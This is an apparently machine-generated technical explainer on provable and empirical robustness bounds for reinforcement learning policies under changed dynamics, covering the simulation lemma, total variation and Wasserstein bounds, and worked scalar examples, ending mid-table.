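# Provable Robustness Bounds and Empirical Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Policies under Changed Dynamics

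## What a robustness claim about a policy says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action from the current state or observation. Engineers train policies for walking robots, racing drones and robot arms, mostly in simulators, where crashes do no damage and thousands of robots can practise at once. The policy then runs on a machine whose mass, friction and motor response differ from the simulated ones. A robustness claim is about how much performance the policy can lose when it moves from the simulator to the machine.

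### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move between states, the probabilities of those moves, and a distribution over starting states. At every step, the policy reads the state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The "Markov" assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. $P$ is called the dynamics or the transition function, and for a robot it describes the physics.

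The return adds up the rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ that the policy collects:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a policy that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is called the effective horizon, and is roughly the number of steps whose rewards contribute substantially to the return. If the dynamics are random, the return varies from run to run. The policy's value at a state is its expected return from that state.

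A system whose state is a single number is small enough to work out by hand:

$$s' = 1.1s + u, \qquad u = -0.2s$$

Without control ($u = 0$), the state grows by 10% per step. The policy applies $u = -0.2s$, so the closed loop (the dynamics and policy together) is $s' = 0.9s$. The state starts at $s = 1$, and each step has a cost of $|s|$, where a cost is a negative reward. After $t$ steps the state is $0.9^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the total discounted cost is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.9) = 9.17$.

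If the true coefficient is $1.1 + \delta$ and the policy stays the same, the closed loop becomes $s' = (0.9 + \delta)s$ and the cost becomes $1/(0.109 - 0.99\delta)$. The environment with $\delta = 0$ is the nominal one, and the others are perturbed.

| δ | Closed loop | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | s' = 0.85s | 6.31 |
| 0 | s' = 0.90s | 9.17 |
| 0.05 | s' = 0.95s | 16.81 |
| 0.10 | s' = 1.00s | 100 |
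| 0.11 | s' = 1.01s | 10,000 |
| 0.12 | s' = 1.02s | infinite |

At $\delta = 0.11$ the state grows without limit, so the controller has failed. The total cost is still finite because discounting shrinks later costs slightly faster than the state grows.

### Changed physics and changed inputs

Physics is only one of the things that can differ. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, place possible disruptions at several points of the loop: the observation that reaches the policy, the reward it learns from, the action on its way to the motors, and the environment itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write out the corresponding optimization problems, and the difference lies in where the altered quantity enters. An altered observation goes into the policy while the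 true state goes on driving the dynamics. An altered action replaces the policy's output, and altered dynamics replace $P$. (Reward errors do their damage during training. A finished policy no longer reads rewards, so for it they change only the score.)

For a fixed policy, an action error can often have the same effect as a dynamics error. If the motor in the scalar example delivers half the commanded force, then $s' = 1.1s - 0.1s = s$, exactly as if $\delta$ were 0.1. A sensor that reads too high by a constant $e$ instead shifts the point where the state settles. The physics is unchanged, but the closed loop becomes $s' = 0.9s - 0.2e$, and the controller drives the state to $-2e$ instead of 0.

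This matters for reading the literature, because some of the best-known certificates for deep reinforcement learning concern observations. They rest on smoothing. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy acts on it. An adversary may then add perturbations of its own, adapting them to everything that has happened so far, as long as their combined size over the episode (the square root of the sum of squares) stays within a budget $B$. Suppose the noisy policy reaches some total reward with probability $p$ when nobody interferes. Under attack it still reaches that reward with probability at least

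$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $p = 0.95$ and $B = \sigma$ this gives 0.74. The idea is that a wide bell curve, shifted a little, still overlaps most of its old position, so the attack cannot make the noisy observations look very different. The proof requires nothing of the policy network.

Later papers vary this method. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits the perturbation at each step separately, and certifies both a radius within which the chosen action cannot change and a lower bound on the cumulative reward. With smoothing, the certified return drops quickly toward zero as the permitted perturbation grows. To address this, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains policies for a larger certified radius and achieves up to twice the certified return of the baselines.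 *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the guarantees to risk-averse objectives.

All of these certificates hold the dynamics fixed. In the definitions of Wu and colleagues, the clean and perturbed runs draw their next states from the same $P$, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that the perturbation leaves the true state unchanged. A certified radius for inputs therefore does not cover a robot that is heavier than its simulated version, because the policy's input contains no error but the same action produces a different motion.

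A change in dynamics can sometimes be expressed as an error in the observations. In the scalar example, $\delta = 0.1$ has the same effect as a sensor that reads half the true state. The state then stays at 1, so the reading is off by 0.5 at every step. Over 100 steps the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of 5, which is large for a 9% error in one coefficient. The equivalence holds only because the single action pushes directly on the single state variable. Most robots have more state variables than motors, and in those robots a false reading generally cannot reproduce the effect of a changed mass.

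### Fixed, drifting and adversarial changes

A robustness claim also has to specify when the dynamics may change. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists sources of error that act on different time scales. An error in a measured mass stays constant for a whole episode. Batteries lose voltage and parts wear, so their parameters drift. Friction under a walking robot can change with each step.

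Much of the work on robust reinforcement learning assumes an adversary that picks new dynamics at every step, regardless of the previous ones. In the pendulum example from *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), this means the mass and rod length can jump to unrelated values from one step to the next. Policies trained against such an adversary tend to be very cautious, because their training covers sequences of changes that may never occur. The paper instead limits how far the parameters can move in one step to at most some $L$, which suits a rod that slowly stretches.

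In the scalar example, if $\delta$ starts at 0, moves by at most 0.01 a step and can reach 0.05, the worst total cost is 15.29, compared with 16.81 for a constant $\delta$ of 0.05. Without this drift limit, an adversary that can choose any $\delta$ up to 0.05 at every step still can't raise the cost above 16.81, because the largest $\delta$ is always the most harmful.

The worst case over fixed dynamics and the worst case over dynamics that change over time do not coincide in general. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a single action, where the reward is 1 for staying put and 0 for moving. The dynamics may be any mixture of "go to the first state" and "go to the second state". An adversary that alternates between the two keeps the system moving forever, so the return is 0. The return is positive under any fixed mixture, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the worst one gives about 50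 out of a possible 100.

So a guarantee against a step-by-step adversary also covers fixed and drifting parameters within the same set, but a guarantee for fixed parameters may not cover the other two cases. An important exception comes from a 2005 result of Garud Iyengar, quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024). If the adversary may choose the next-state distribution separately for each state and action, its best reply to a policy that depends only on the current state is to make the same choices every time. Iyengar thought the fixed model was the right one for estimation error, where the true dynamics do not change but the designer does not know them exactly.

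### The form of a bound

Most theoretical guarantees in this field share one shape. Write $J(P)$ for the expected return of a given policy under dynamics $P$. Then

$$d(P, P') \le \varepsilon \quad \Longrightarrow \quad J(P) - J(P') \le g(\varepsilon).$$

If the perturbed dynamics $P'$ lie within $\varepsilon$ of the nominal ones, the policy loses at most $g(\varepsilon)$. For the scalar example, with $|\delta|$ as the distance, the exact answer is

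$$g(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{0.109 - 0.99\varepsilon} - \frac{1}{0.109}$$

as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.1101. Beyond that point the loss has no limit. With a neural network and a robot nobody can solve the system like this, so $g$ comes out of a chain of inequalities and usually overstates the loss. Sometimes it overstates so badly that the bound is vacuous: if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, every return lies between 0 and 100, and a promise to lose no more than 100 is true of any policy whatever.

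Such a bound depends on three choices, one of which is the distance $d$. For random dynamics, $d$ compares probability distributions, for instance by total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) or by Wasserstein distance (the average distance probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other).

Another is an account of how a one-step error grows. At $\delta = 0.05$, the perturbed and nominal states differ by 0.05 after one step and by 0.25 after ten. Later the gap narrows because both states shrink toward zero. In a system that amplifies small differences, the gap would keep growing, and $g$ has to reflect whichever behaviour the assumptions allow.

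The last part of a robustness claim is the set of environments it covers, which theorists call the uncertainty set. Here the set contains every system of the form $s' = (1.1 + \delta)s + u$ with $|\delta| \le \varepsilon$. A system whose motor responds one step late is outside the set, however large $\varepsilon$ is.

### Every environment, most environments, tested settings

"The cost stays below 17 for every $\delta$ between −0.05 and 0.05" is a claim about all environments in a set. It needs a proof, and one counterexample disproves it. Searching for such a counterexample is a field called falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification from estimating the probability of failure, which it describes as important for acceptance and certification.

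A probabilistic robustness claim depends on a distribution over environments. If $\delta$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, the cost stays below 17 in roughly 84% of environments. It is infinite in about 1.4% of them, so the average cost is infinite even though the policy performs acceptably in most environments. Probabilistic claims can come from sampling alone. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) treats the policy as a black box, runs independent episodes and computes an upper limit on its failure probability at a stated level of confidence. The result holds for the distribution it sampled from.

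The weakest claim covers only the settings tested. Runs at $\delta = -0.05$, 0 and 0.05 give costs of 6.31, 9.17 and 16.81. Anyone who knows that the cost rises steadily with $\delta$ can estimate the values in between, but this is rarely known for a neural network. Without that knowledge, three runs in a deterministic system establish the cost only at those three settings and give no indication that it is 100 at $\delta = 0.10$.

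A worst-case guarantee over a small set of environments may be less useful than a high probability of success over a realistic range. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) compares a controller that is stable for every parameter value in a chosen set with one that is unstable for some of those values. When the parameters follow a probability distribution, the first controller can still be much more likely to fail. All of its failures would come from values outside the set, which the worst-case guarantee does not cover.

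### One policy or a training method

Each of the claims so far is about one policy with fixed weights. The claim "training with randomized physics makes policies more robust" is about a method, which produces a different policy each time it runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that performance could vary greatly when only the random seed changed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several widely cited improvements on a set of Atari games vanished or reversed once researchers accounted for statistical uncertainty.

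Repeated tests of one policy also vary, and this variation is easy to confuse with differences between training seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured both on a low-cost robot arm, using policies that learned from demonstrations. With the ACT training recipe, models from four seeds differed no more than expected by chance. With SmolVLA, the seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. A thousand trials of a single SmolVLA model would have measured that model's success rate precisely without revealing the differences between seeds. Similarly, retraining a certified network means redoing the proof, unless the proof used only properties that the new network shares.

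### Reality gap and performance gap

When the nominal environment is a simulator and the perturbed one is the real world, the terms change slightly. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the two environments the reality gap, and the difference in one policy's performance between them the performance gap. The part of the reality gap that concerns dynamics is

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D\left(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right],$$

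an average, over states and actions from the real system, of some measure $D$ of how far the two predictions for the next state differ. A second term does the same for observations. The performance gap is $|J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}|$.

The absolute value does not show whether the cost rises or falls. In the scalar example, the cost rises by about 7.6 if the real coefficient is 1.15 and falls by about 2.9 if it is 1.05, although the simulator's error at any given state is the same size in both cases.

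A small performance gap also does not show that the simulator is accurate. Suppose the real coefficient is 1.15 and the real motor is 25% stronger than the simulated one. The policy $u = -0.2s$ then gives $1.15s - 0.25s = 0.9s$, as in simulation. Its performance gap is zero, and so is the dynamics gap averaged over the states and actions it visits, even though the simulator has both physical parameters wrong. Under the policy $u = -0.3s$, the errors no longer cancel, and the cost is 4.81 in simulation and 4.30 on the real system.

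## The simulation lemma and bounds from total variation distance

The simulation lemma is the best-known bound on how much return a policy can lose when the dynamics change. It requires only bounded rewards, a discount factor or fixed episode length, and a limit on how much the next-state probabilities can change per step. It applies to any policy, including an unanalyzed neural network.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the lemma for an algorithm that builds a model of its environment from experience and needs a rule for when the model is good enough to plan with. Their version requires every transition probability in the model to be within some $\alpha$ of the true one. For the returns to agree within $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ has to be of the order $(\varepsilon/NTG)^2$, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the number of steps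 and $G$ the largest possible return over those steps. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so $N$ is infinite and the condition is useless. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, recount that Kakade, Kearns and Langford limited the total error over all next states instead in 2003, which removed $N$ from the condition.

### One policy in two environments

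Fix a policy. Write $P(x \mid s)$ for the probability that its action in state $s$ leads to state $x$ in the nominal environment, and $P'(x \mid s)$ for the same probability in the perturbed one. Both environments pay the same rewards, between 0 and 1. Suppose that at every state

$$\sum_x \left|P(x \mid s) - P'(x \mid s)\right| \le \varepsilon_T.$$

The sum is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. So with $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, the probability of any event can differ by at most one percentage point per step.

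The policy's values $V$ and $V'$ in the two environments satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits a value into the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_x P(x \mid s)\,V(x), \qquad V'(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_x P'(x \mid s)\,V'(x).$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards. Adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum_x P'(x \mid s)V(x)$ then gives

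$$V(s) - V'(s) = \gamma \sum_x \left[P(x \mid s) - P'(x \mid s)\right]V(x) + \gamma \sum_x P'(x \mid s)\left[V(x) - V'(x)\right].$$

The first sum is the value lost by taking one step under the changed dynamics and then following the nominal dynamics. The second sum is the value lost because all later steps also follow the changed dynamics.

Every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Since $P$ and $P'$ both sum to 1, subtracting a constant from $V$ leaves the first sum unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint, $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, leaves numbers no larger than that midpoint in size, so the first term is at most $\gamma\varepsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. The second term is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest gap between $V$ and $V'$ at any state. Therefore

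$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon appears twice in the bound because one wrong step can lose up to a whole return, and a wrong step can happen at any point along the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the maximum return is 100. The bound on the loss is 9.9 with $\varepsilon_T = 0.002$ and 99 with $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, which is nearly vacuous.

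Published versions of this bound are often even looser. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026), a paper on adapting policies to new dynamics, uses the same expression with a leading constant of 2, although the proof above gives ½ for an L1 error and 1 for a total variation error.

### Tracking the overlap

Lobel and Parr traced the looseness of the bound to how the standard proof adds up errors. The proof in effect adds $\varepsilon_T$ to the L1 distance between the two state distributions at every step, giving $t\varepsilon_T$ after $t$ steps. But the L1 distance between two probability distributions can't exceed 2. With $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, the total reaches 2 at step 100 and keeps growing.

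Their proof follows the overlap instead. Let $p_t$ and $p'_t$ be the distributions of the state after $t$ steps, and let

$$m_t = \sum_x \min\left(p_t(x),\, p'_t(x)\right).$$

This is the probability mass that the two runs still share. An L1 distance of $d$ corresponds to an overlap of $1 - d/2$. Both runs start in the same state, so $m_0 = 1$. Wherever shared mass sits, the two dynamics send at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon_T/2$ of it to the same next states, and so

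$$m_t \ge (1 - \varepsilon_T/2)^t.$$

Shared mass earns the same reward in both environments. On the remaining mass, the nominal run earns at most 1 and the perturbed run at least 0, so the expected rewards at step $t$ differ by at most $1 - m_t$. Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$V(s) - V'(s) \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[1 - (1-\varepsilon_T/2)^t\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

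For $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, the new bound on the loss is 49.75, about half the old bound. For $\varepsilon_T = 0.002$, it is 9.0, only slightly below the old bound of 9.9. The old bound is the linear approximation to the new one near zero error, so the improvement is greatest when errors are large and horizons are long.

As a share of the maximum return, with $d = \varepsilon_T/2$ for the total variation distance, the bound is

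$$\frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma+\gamma d}.$$

The bound allows a loss of half the return when the total variation distance $d$ satisfies $\gamma d = 1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is a distance of about 1%. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth, the distance must be at most 0.11%.

The same argument works for episodes of $H$ steps without discounting. The old bound becomes $\varepsilon_T H(H-1)/4$, and the tight one

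$$H - \frac{2}{\varepsilon_T}\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon_T/2)^H\right).$$

With 100 steps and $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, the two bounds allow losses of 49.5 and 36.6. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the simpler $H^2\varepsilon_T$, which comes to 200 here, twice the largest possible return. The constant hardly matters in that paper, which needs only a bound that is polynomial in $H$, but it would matter to someone certifying a robot.

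### What "tight" means

Lobel and Parr prove that the formula can't be improved, by constructing a pair of two-state environments that attains it. In the nominal environment, the policy stays in the first state forever and earns 1 at every step. In the perturbed environment, it moves to the second state with probability $\varepsilon_T/2$ per step, stays there, and earns nothing. For example, if a walking robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up, its return drops from 100 to 50.25. The loss of 49.75 equals the value given by the formula.

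So no smaller bound can hold if it depends only on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_T$. In a particular environment, though, the loss may be far below the bound. Suppose the robot gets up with probability ½ at each step on the ground, in both environments. The distance between the dynamics is still $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, but the return is now 98.08 and the loss only 1.92. If the robot also earned 1 per step on the ground, the loss would be zero.

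### Policies optimized in the wrong model

The lemma compares one policy in two environments. A designer who trains in a simulator may also ask how much better the policy would have been after training on the real dynamics. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal in reality and $\hat\pi$ optimal in the simulator. Then

$$V_{\text{real}}^{\pi^*} - V_{\text{real}}^{\hat\pi} = \left[V_{\text{real}}^{\pi^*} - V_{\text{sim}}^{\pi^*}\right] + \left[V_{\text{sim}}^{\pi^*} - V_{\text{sim}}^{\hat\pi}\right] + \left[V_{\text{sim}}^{\hat\pi} - V_{\text{real}}^{\hat\pi}\right].$$

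The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the simulator. The lemma bounds each of the other two, so the total loss is at most twice the bound for a single policy, provided the limit $\varepsilon_T$ holds for both policies. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three brackets with a different bound on the outer two. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the doubled bound is 18.0 for $\varepsilon_T = 0.002$ and 99.5 for $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$.

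The factor of 2 reflects losses that can actually occur. Suppose a robot has two gaits. The fast gait earns 1 per step and is safe in reality, but in the simulator it has a 0.1% chance per step of a fall that ends all reward. The slow gait earns 0.91 per step and is safe in the simulator, but in reality it has the same 0.1% risk. In the simulator the slow gait is worth 91 and the fast one 90.99, so training selects the slow gait. On the real robot the slow gait earns 82.8, while the fast gait would have earned 100. The loss is 17.2, close to the bound of 18.0.

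Policy optimization tends to find such cases because it favours behaviour whose value the simulator overestimates. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model that is 99% accurate on average can still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They therefore train the simulator against policies chosen to maximize the gap between simulated and real value. In a controlled two-dimensional test, this cut the prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

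### Small physical errors and large distances

Total variation is convenient because it requires no smoothness, so both the dynamics and the policy can be discontinuous. *Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs under Average Cost* (2023) makes the general point that an approximate model's closeness in total variation directly controls the value difference for any policy.

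Total variation distance has a serious drawback for physical systems. In the earlier scalar system $s' = (1.1+\delta)s + u$ with $u = -0.2s$, the nominal next state from $s = 1$ is exactly 0.9, and the perturbed one is exactly $0.9 + \delta$. Each next-state distribution puts all its probability on a single point, so if $\delta$ is anything other than 0, the distributions don't overlap and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. An error of one part in a million therefore gives the same distance as an error of 50%. Kara and Yüksel (2018) note this for deterministic systems in general in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*.

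To keep rewards between 0 and 1, let the reward at each step be $1 - |s|$, or 0 if $|s|$ exceeds 1. Starting at $s = 1$, the nominal return is 90.8, and the return at $\delta = 0.05$ is 83.2. The true loss is therefore 7.6, while the tight bound allows a loss of up to 99, the largest possible total of all rewards after the first.

Random noise in the next state gives the two distributions some overlap. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the change in dynamics shifts the mean by $\mu$, the total variation distance is $2\Phi(\mu/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The table is for a shift of $\mu = 0.05$ at every state and $\gamma = 0.99$.

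| Noise σ | Total variation | Old bound on loss | Tight bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,900 | 99.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.383 | 3,791 | 97.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 395 | 79.8 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 39.5 | 28.3 |

Even with noise of 0.5, half the distance between the starting state and the target, the bound allows a loss of about 80 out of 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require a shift under 0.3% of the noise's standard deviation. The bound also tightens as the system gets noisier, the opposite of what an engineer would want from a measure of reliability. Extra dimensions loosen it. With 36 state variables, each shifted by 0.05 under independent noise of 0.5, the total variation distance rises to 0.24 and the allowed loss to 96.

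Dann and colleagues describe a similar problem caused by irrelevant detail. If a television in the background shows static, a simulator that leaves out the static doesn't match the distribution of what happens in the room, but every policy that ignores the television has the same value in the simulator as in the room.

Total variation distance is also difficult to estimate from data. Kara and Yüksel observe that the distribution of recorded samples does not, in general, converge to the true distribution in total variation. If the true distribution is continuous, the distance stays at 1 however many samples are collected, because the samples occupy isolated points that have zero probability under the true distribution. Statisticians can recover convergence by estimating the density of the noise, but they have to assume that it has one.

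A distance that accounts for how far the next state moves, such as the Wasserstein distance, is an obvious remedy but needs further assumptions. Kara and Yüksel show why with an example. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into narrow stripes, labelled alternately L and R. In the real system, the next state is uniformly random whatever the controller does. In the model, a controller that starts in L and always chooses action 1 stays in L forever. Action 1 costs $x$, the current position, and action 0 costs 2. A policy can be optimal in the model from a start in L and still choose action 0 everywhere in R, because in the model it never goes there. In the real system it lands in R half the time, so its average cost per step is about 1.25, while the best possible is 0.5.

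Making the stripes narrower brings the model arbitrarily close to reality in Wasserstein distance, but the cost stays near 1.25. The total variation distance stays at ½, so it still reflects the problem. Kara and Yüksel also show that the excess cost vanishes in the limit if the policy is optimal in the model from every starting state, which this policy is not.

The lemma also requires bounded rewards, so it does not apply to the original cost $|s|$, which has no upper limit. The values at $\delta = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$ are $9.17|s|$ and $16.81|s|$, so the gap between them grows without limit as $|s|$ does. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) divides the gap at each state by a weight $w(s)$ that grows with $|s|$. For $w(s) = 1 + |s|$, the largest weighted gap is 7.6.

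Bozkurt and colleagues' method requires a form of stability in which the expected weight grows by at most a factor of $\kappa$ per step, with $\gamma\kappa$ below 1. In the scalar system, this condition holds at $\delta = 0.11$, where $\gamma\kappa = 0.9999$, and fails at $\delta = 0.12$, where the total cost also becomes infinite. Earlier work usually required such stability under every policy, but their method requires it only under a few, including the optimal policies of the two models.

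### Using the spread of the policy's values

The robot that cannot get up loses so much because one slip takes it from a state worth 100 to a state worth 0. For the robot that can get up, lying on the ground is still worth 98.02, so a fall costs little. The derivation of the lemma ignored this difference when it let $V$ range over everything from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Keeping the actual range gives

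$$V(s) - V'(s) \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}\left(\max_x V(x) - \min_x V(x)\right).$$

For the robot that gets up, the spread is 1.98, the bound is 1.96 and the true loss was 1.92. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) calls the spread the Value Function Range and proves a bound of this type. That bound has an extra factor of 2, which subtracting the midpoint removes.

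The spread is small when the policy recovers quickly from every state. If the policy needs at most 20 steps on average to get from any state back to one of the best states, it misses at most 20 steps' worth of reward, so the spread is at most 20. With $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is then at most 19.8. But the minimum is taken over all states, including ones the policy almost never visits, so a single state from which the policy cannot recover can raise the spread back to 100.

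Computing the bound for a simulated robot therefore requires the policy's value at its worst state, which a neural network trained to predict values can only estimate. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that these values are hard to estimate, so in training they constrain the average return over the worst fraction of runs, which is easier to measure. Their policies were more robust than the baselines to disturbances in simulated control tasks, but this constraint does not limit the spread of values over all states, so it does not provide a number for the bound.

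Behind all these versions is an exact identity. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives it for the value of a first action followed by the policy. For the policy's value at each state it reads

$$V - V' = \gamma\,(I - \gamma P')^{-1}(P - P')\,V,$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are now matrices of transition probabilities under the policy. To compute the loss, run the policy in the perturbed environment. At each state it visits, work out how much the changed dynamics lower the average nominal value of the next state. The discounted sum of these amounts, times $\gamma$, is the loss.

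Errors at states the policy never reaches therefore add nothing to the difference in return. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that replaces the worst-state distance with an average over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned model. This helps if, for example, a simulator is accurate on flat ground but poor on ice, and the robot stays off the ice. When the average is over states visited in the simulator, however, the identity uses the values from the real environment. These are unknown, so the proof has to bound them by the maximum return. Using the simulator's values instead requires averaging over the states the policy visits in reality.

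Bozkurt and colleagues use the spread of the simulator's optimal values to bound the loss of a policy that is optimal in the simulator. If rewards are bounded and the same in the simulator and the real system, the loss relative to the best real policy is at most $\gamma\varepsilon_T/(1-\gamma)$ times that spread. A designer can compute the spread without real data, at least when the simulator is small enough to solve exactly.

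Estimating the distance $\varepsilon_T$ still requires data from the real system. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives a safety guarantee that does not depend on $\varepsilon_T$. Each new policy is tested on data that an existing safe controller has collected on the real system, with each recorded run reweighted by how likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. If the simulator is poor, the test requires more data, but the guarantee still holds at full strength.

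## Lipschitz bounds on the loss of return

Unlike total variation distance, Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the predicted next states are. A bound based on it requires the extra assumption that nearby states have similar futures. Lipschitz constants quantify this assumption. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs, so the constant for $s' = 0.9s$ is 0.9.

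### Measuring how far the next state moves

As a formula, the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over all ways of moving the probability mass:

$$W(P, P') = \inf_{j}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim j}\left[d(x,y)\right].$$

Here $j$ is a transport plan, which gives the amount of mass moved from each point $x$ to each point $y$. The total mass leaving each $x$ must match $P$, and the total arriving at each $y$ must match $P'$.

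*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares the Wasserstein distance with two alternatives. In its example, the environment adds or subtracts a constant $c_1$ with equal probability, and a model of it adds or subtracts $c_2$. Starting from a single state, the total variation distance is 1 whenever the two constants differ. The KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is infinite because the model gives zero probability to outcomes that occur in the environment. The Wasserstein distance is $|c_1 - c_2|$ because each half of the probability mass has to move that far.

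By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, Wasserstein distance also equals the largest difference in expected value that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have under the two distributions. So if a policy's value function has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, replacing $P$ by $P'$ for one step changes the expected value of the next state by at most $L_V\,W(P,P')$. The simulation lemma instead bounds this change by the total variation distance times the whole range of the value function.

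This is an improvement only if the distance between states is related to the difference in their values. Asadi and colleagues tested this on 100,000 pairs of small random environments and random models of them, each with ten numbered states. When a state's reward was its number, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, Wasserstein error correlated strongly with the error in predicted value. When rewards were random, it had no advantage over the other two measures.

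### How a one-step error grows

Suppose that at every state the nominal and perturbed next-state distributions are within Wasserstein distance $\Delta$ of each other, and that the nominal closed loop has Lipschitz constant $K$. Both runs start in the same state, and $e_n$ is the distance between their state distributions after $n$ steps.

To bound $e_n$, take the perturbed distribution after $n-1$ steps and apply the *nominal* dynamics to it once. The result is within $Ke_{n-1}$ of the nominal distribution at step $n$, because the nominal dynamics stretch distances by at most $K$. It is also within $\Delta$ of the perturbed distribution at step $n$, because only the last step differs. By the triangle inequality,

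$$e_n \le K e_{n-1} + \Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_n \le \Delta\left(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}\right).$$

The same argument works with the two environments exchanged, so $K$ can be the smaller of their two constants.

For random dynamics, Asadi and colleagues model each step as a random draw from a set of deterministic functions, with probabilities that do not depend on the state. $K$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any function in the set, and it can be large even in very simple environments. In their grid world, each function moves a robot one square in a given direction unless an obstacle is in the way. If two robots, one directly above the other, both try to move right and an obstacle blocks only one of them, the distance between them, counted in squares along the grid, grows from 1 to 2, so the constant is 2.

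To turn the state error into a loss of return, let the reward or cost have constant $K_R$. The expected rewards at step $n$ then differ by at most $K_R e_n$. Adding these differences up with discounting gives

$$|V(s) - V'(s)| \le \frac{\gamma K_R \Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}.$$

The sum is finite only if $\gamma K$ is below 1, so $K$ can exceed 1 with discounting, up to 1.0101 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The table shows both bounds for $\Delta = 0.05$, $K_R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

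| K | State error after 10 steps | After 100 steps | Bound on loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 45.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 495 |
| 1.01 | 0.52 | 8.5 | 49,500 |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 6,890 | none |

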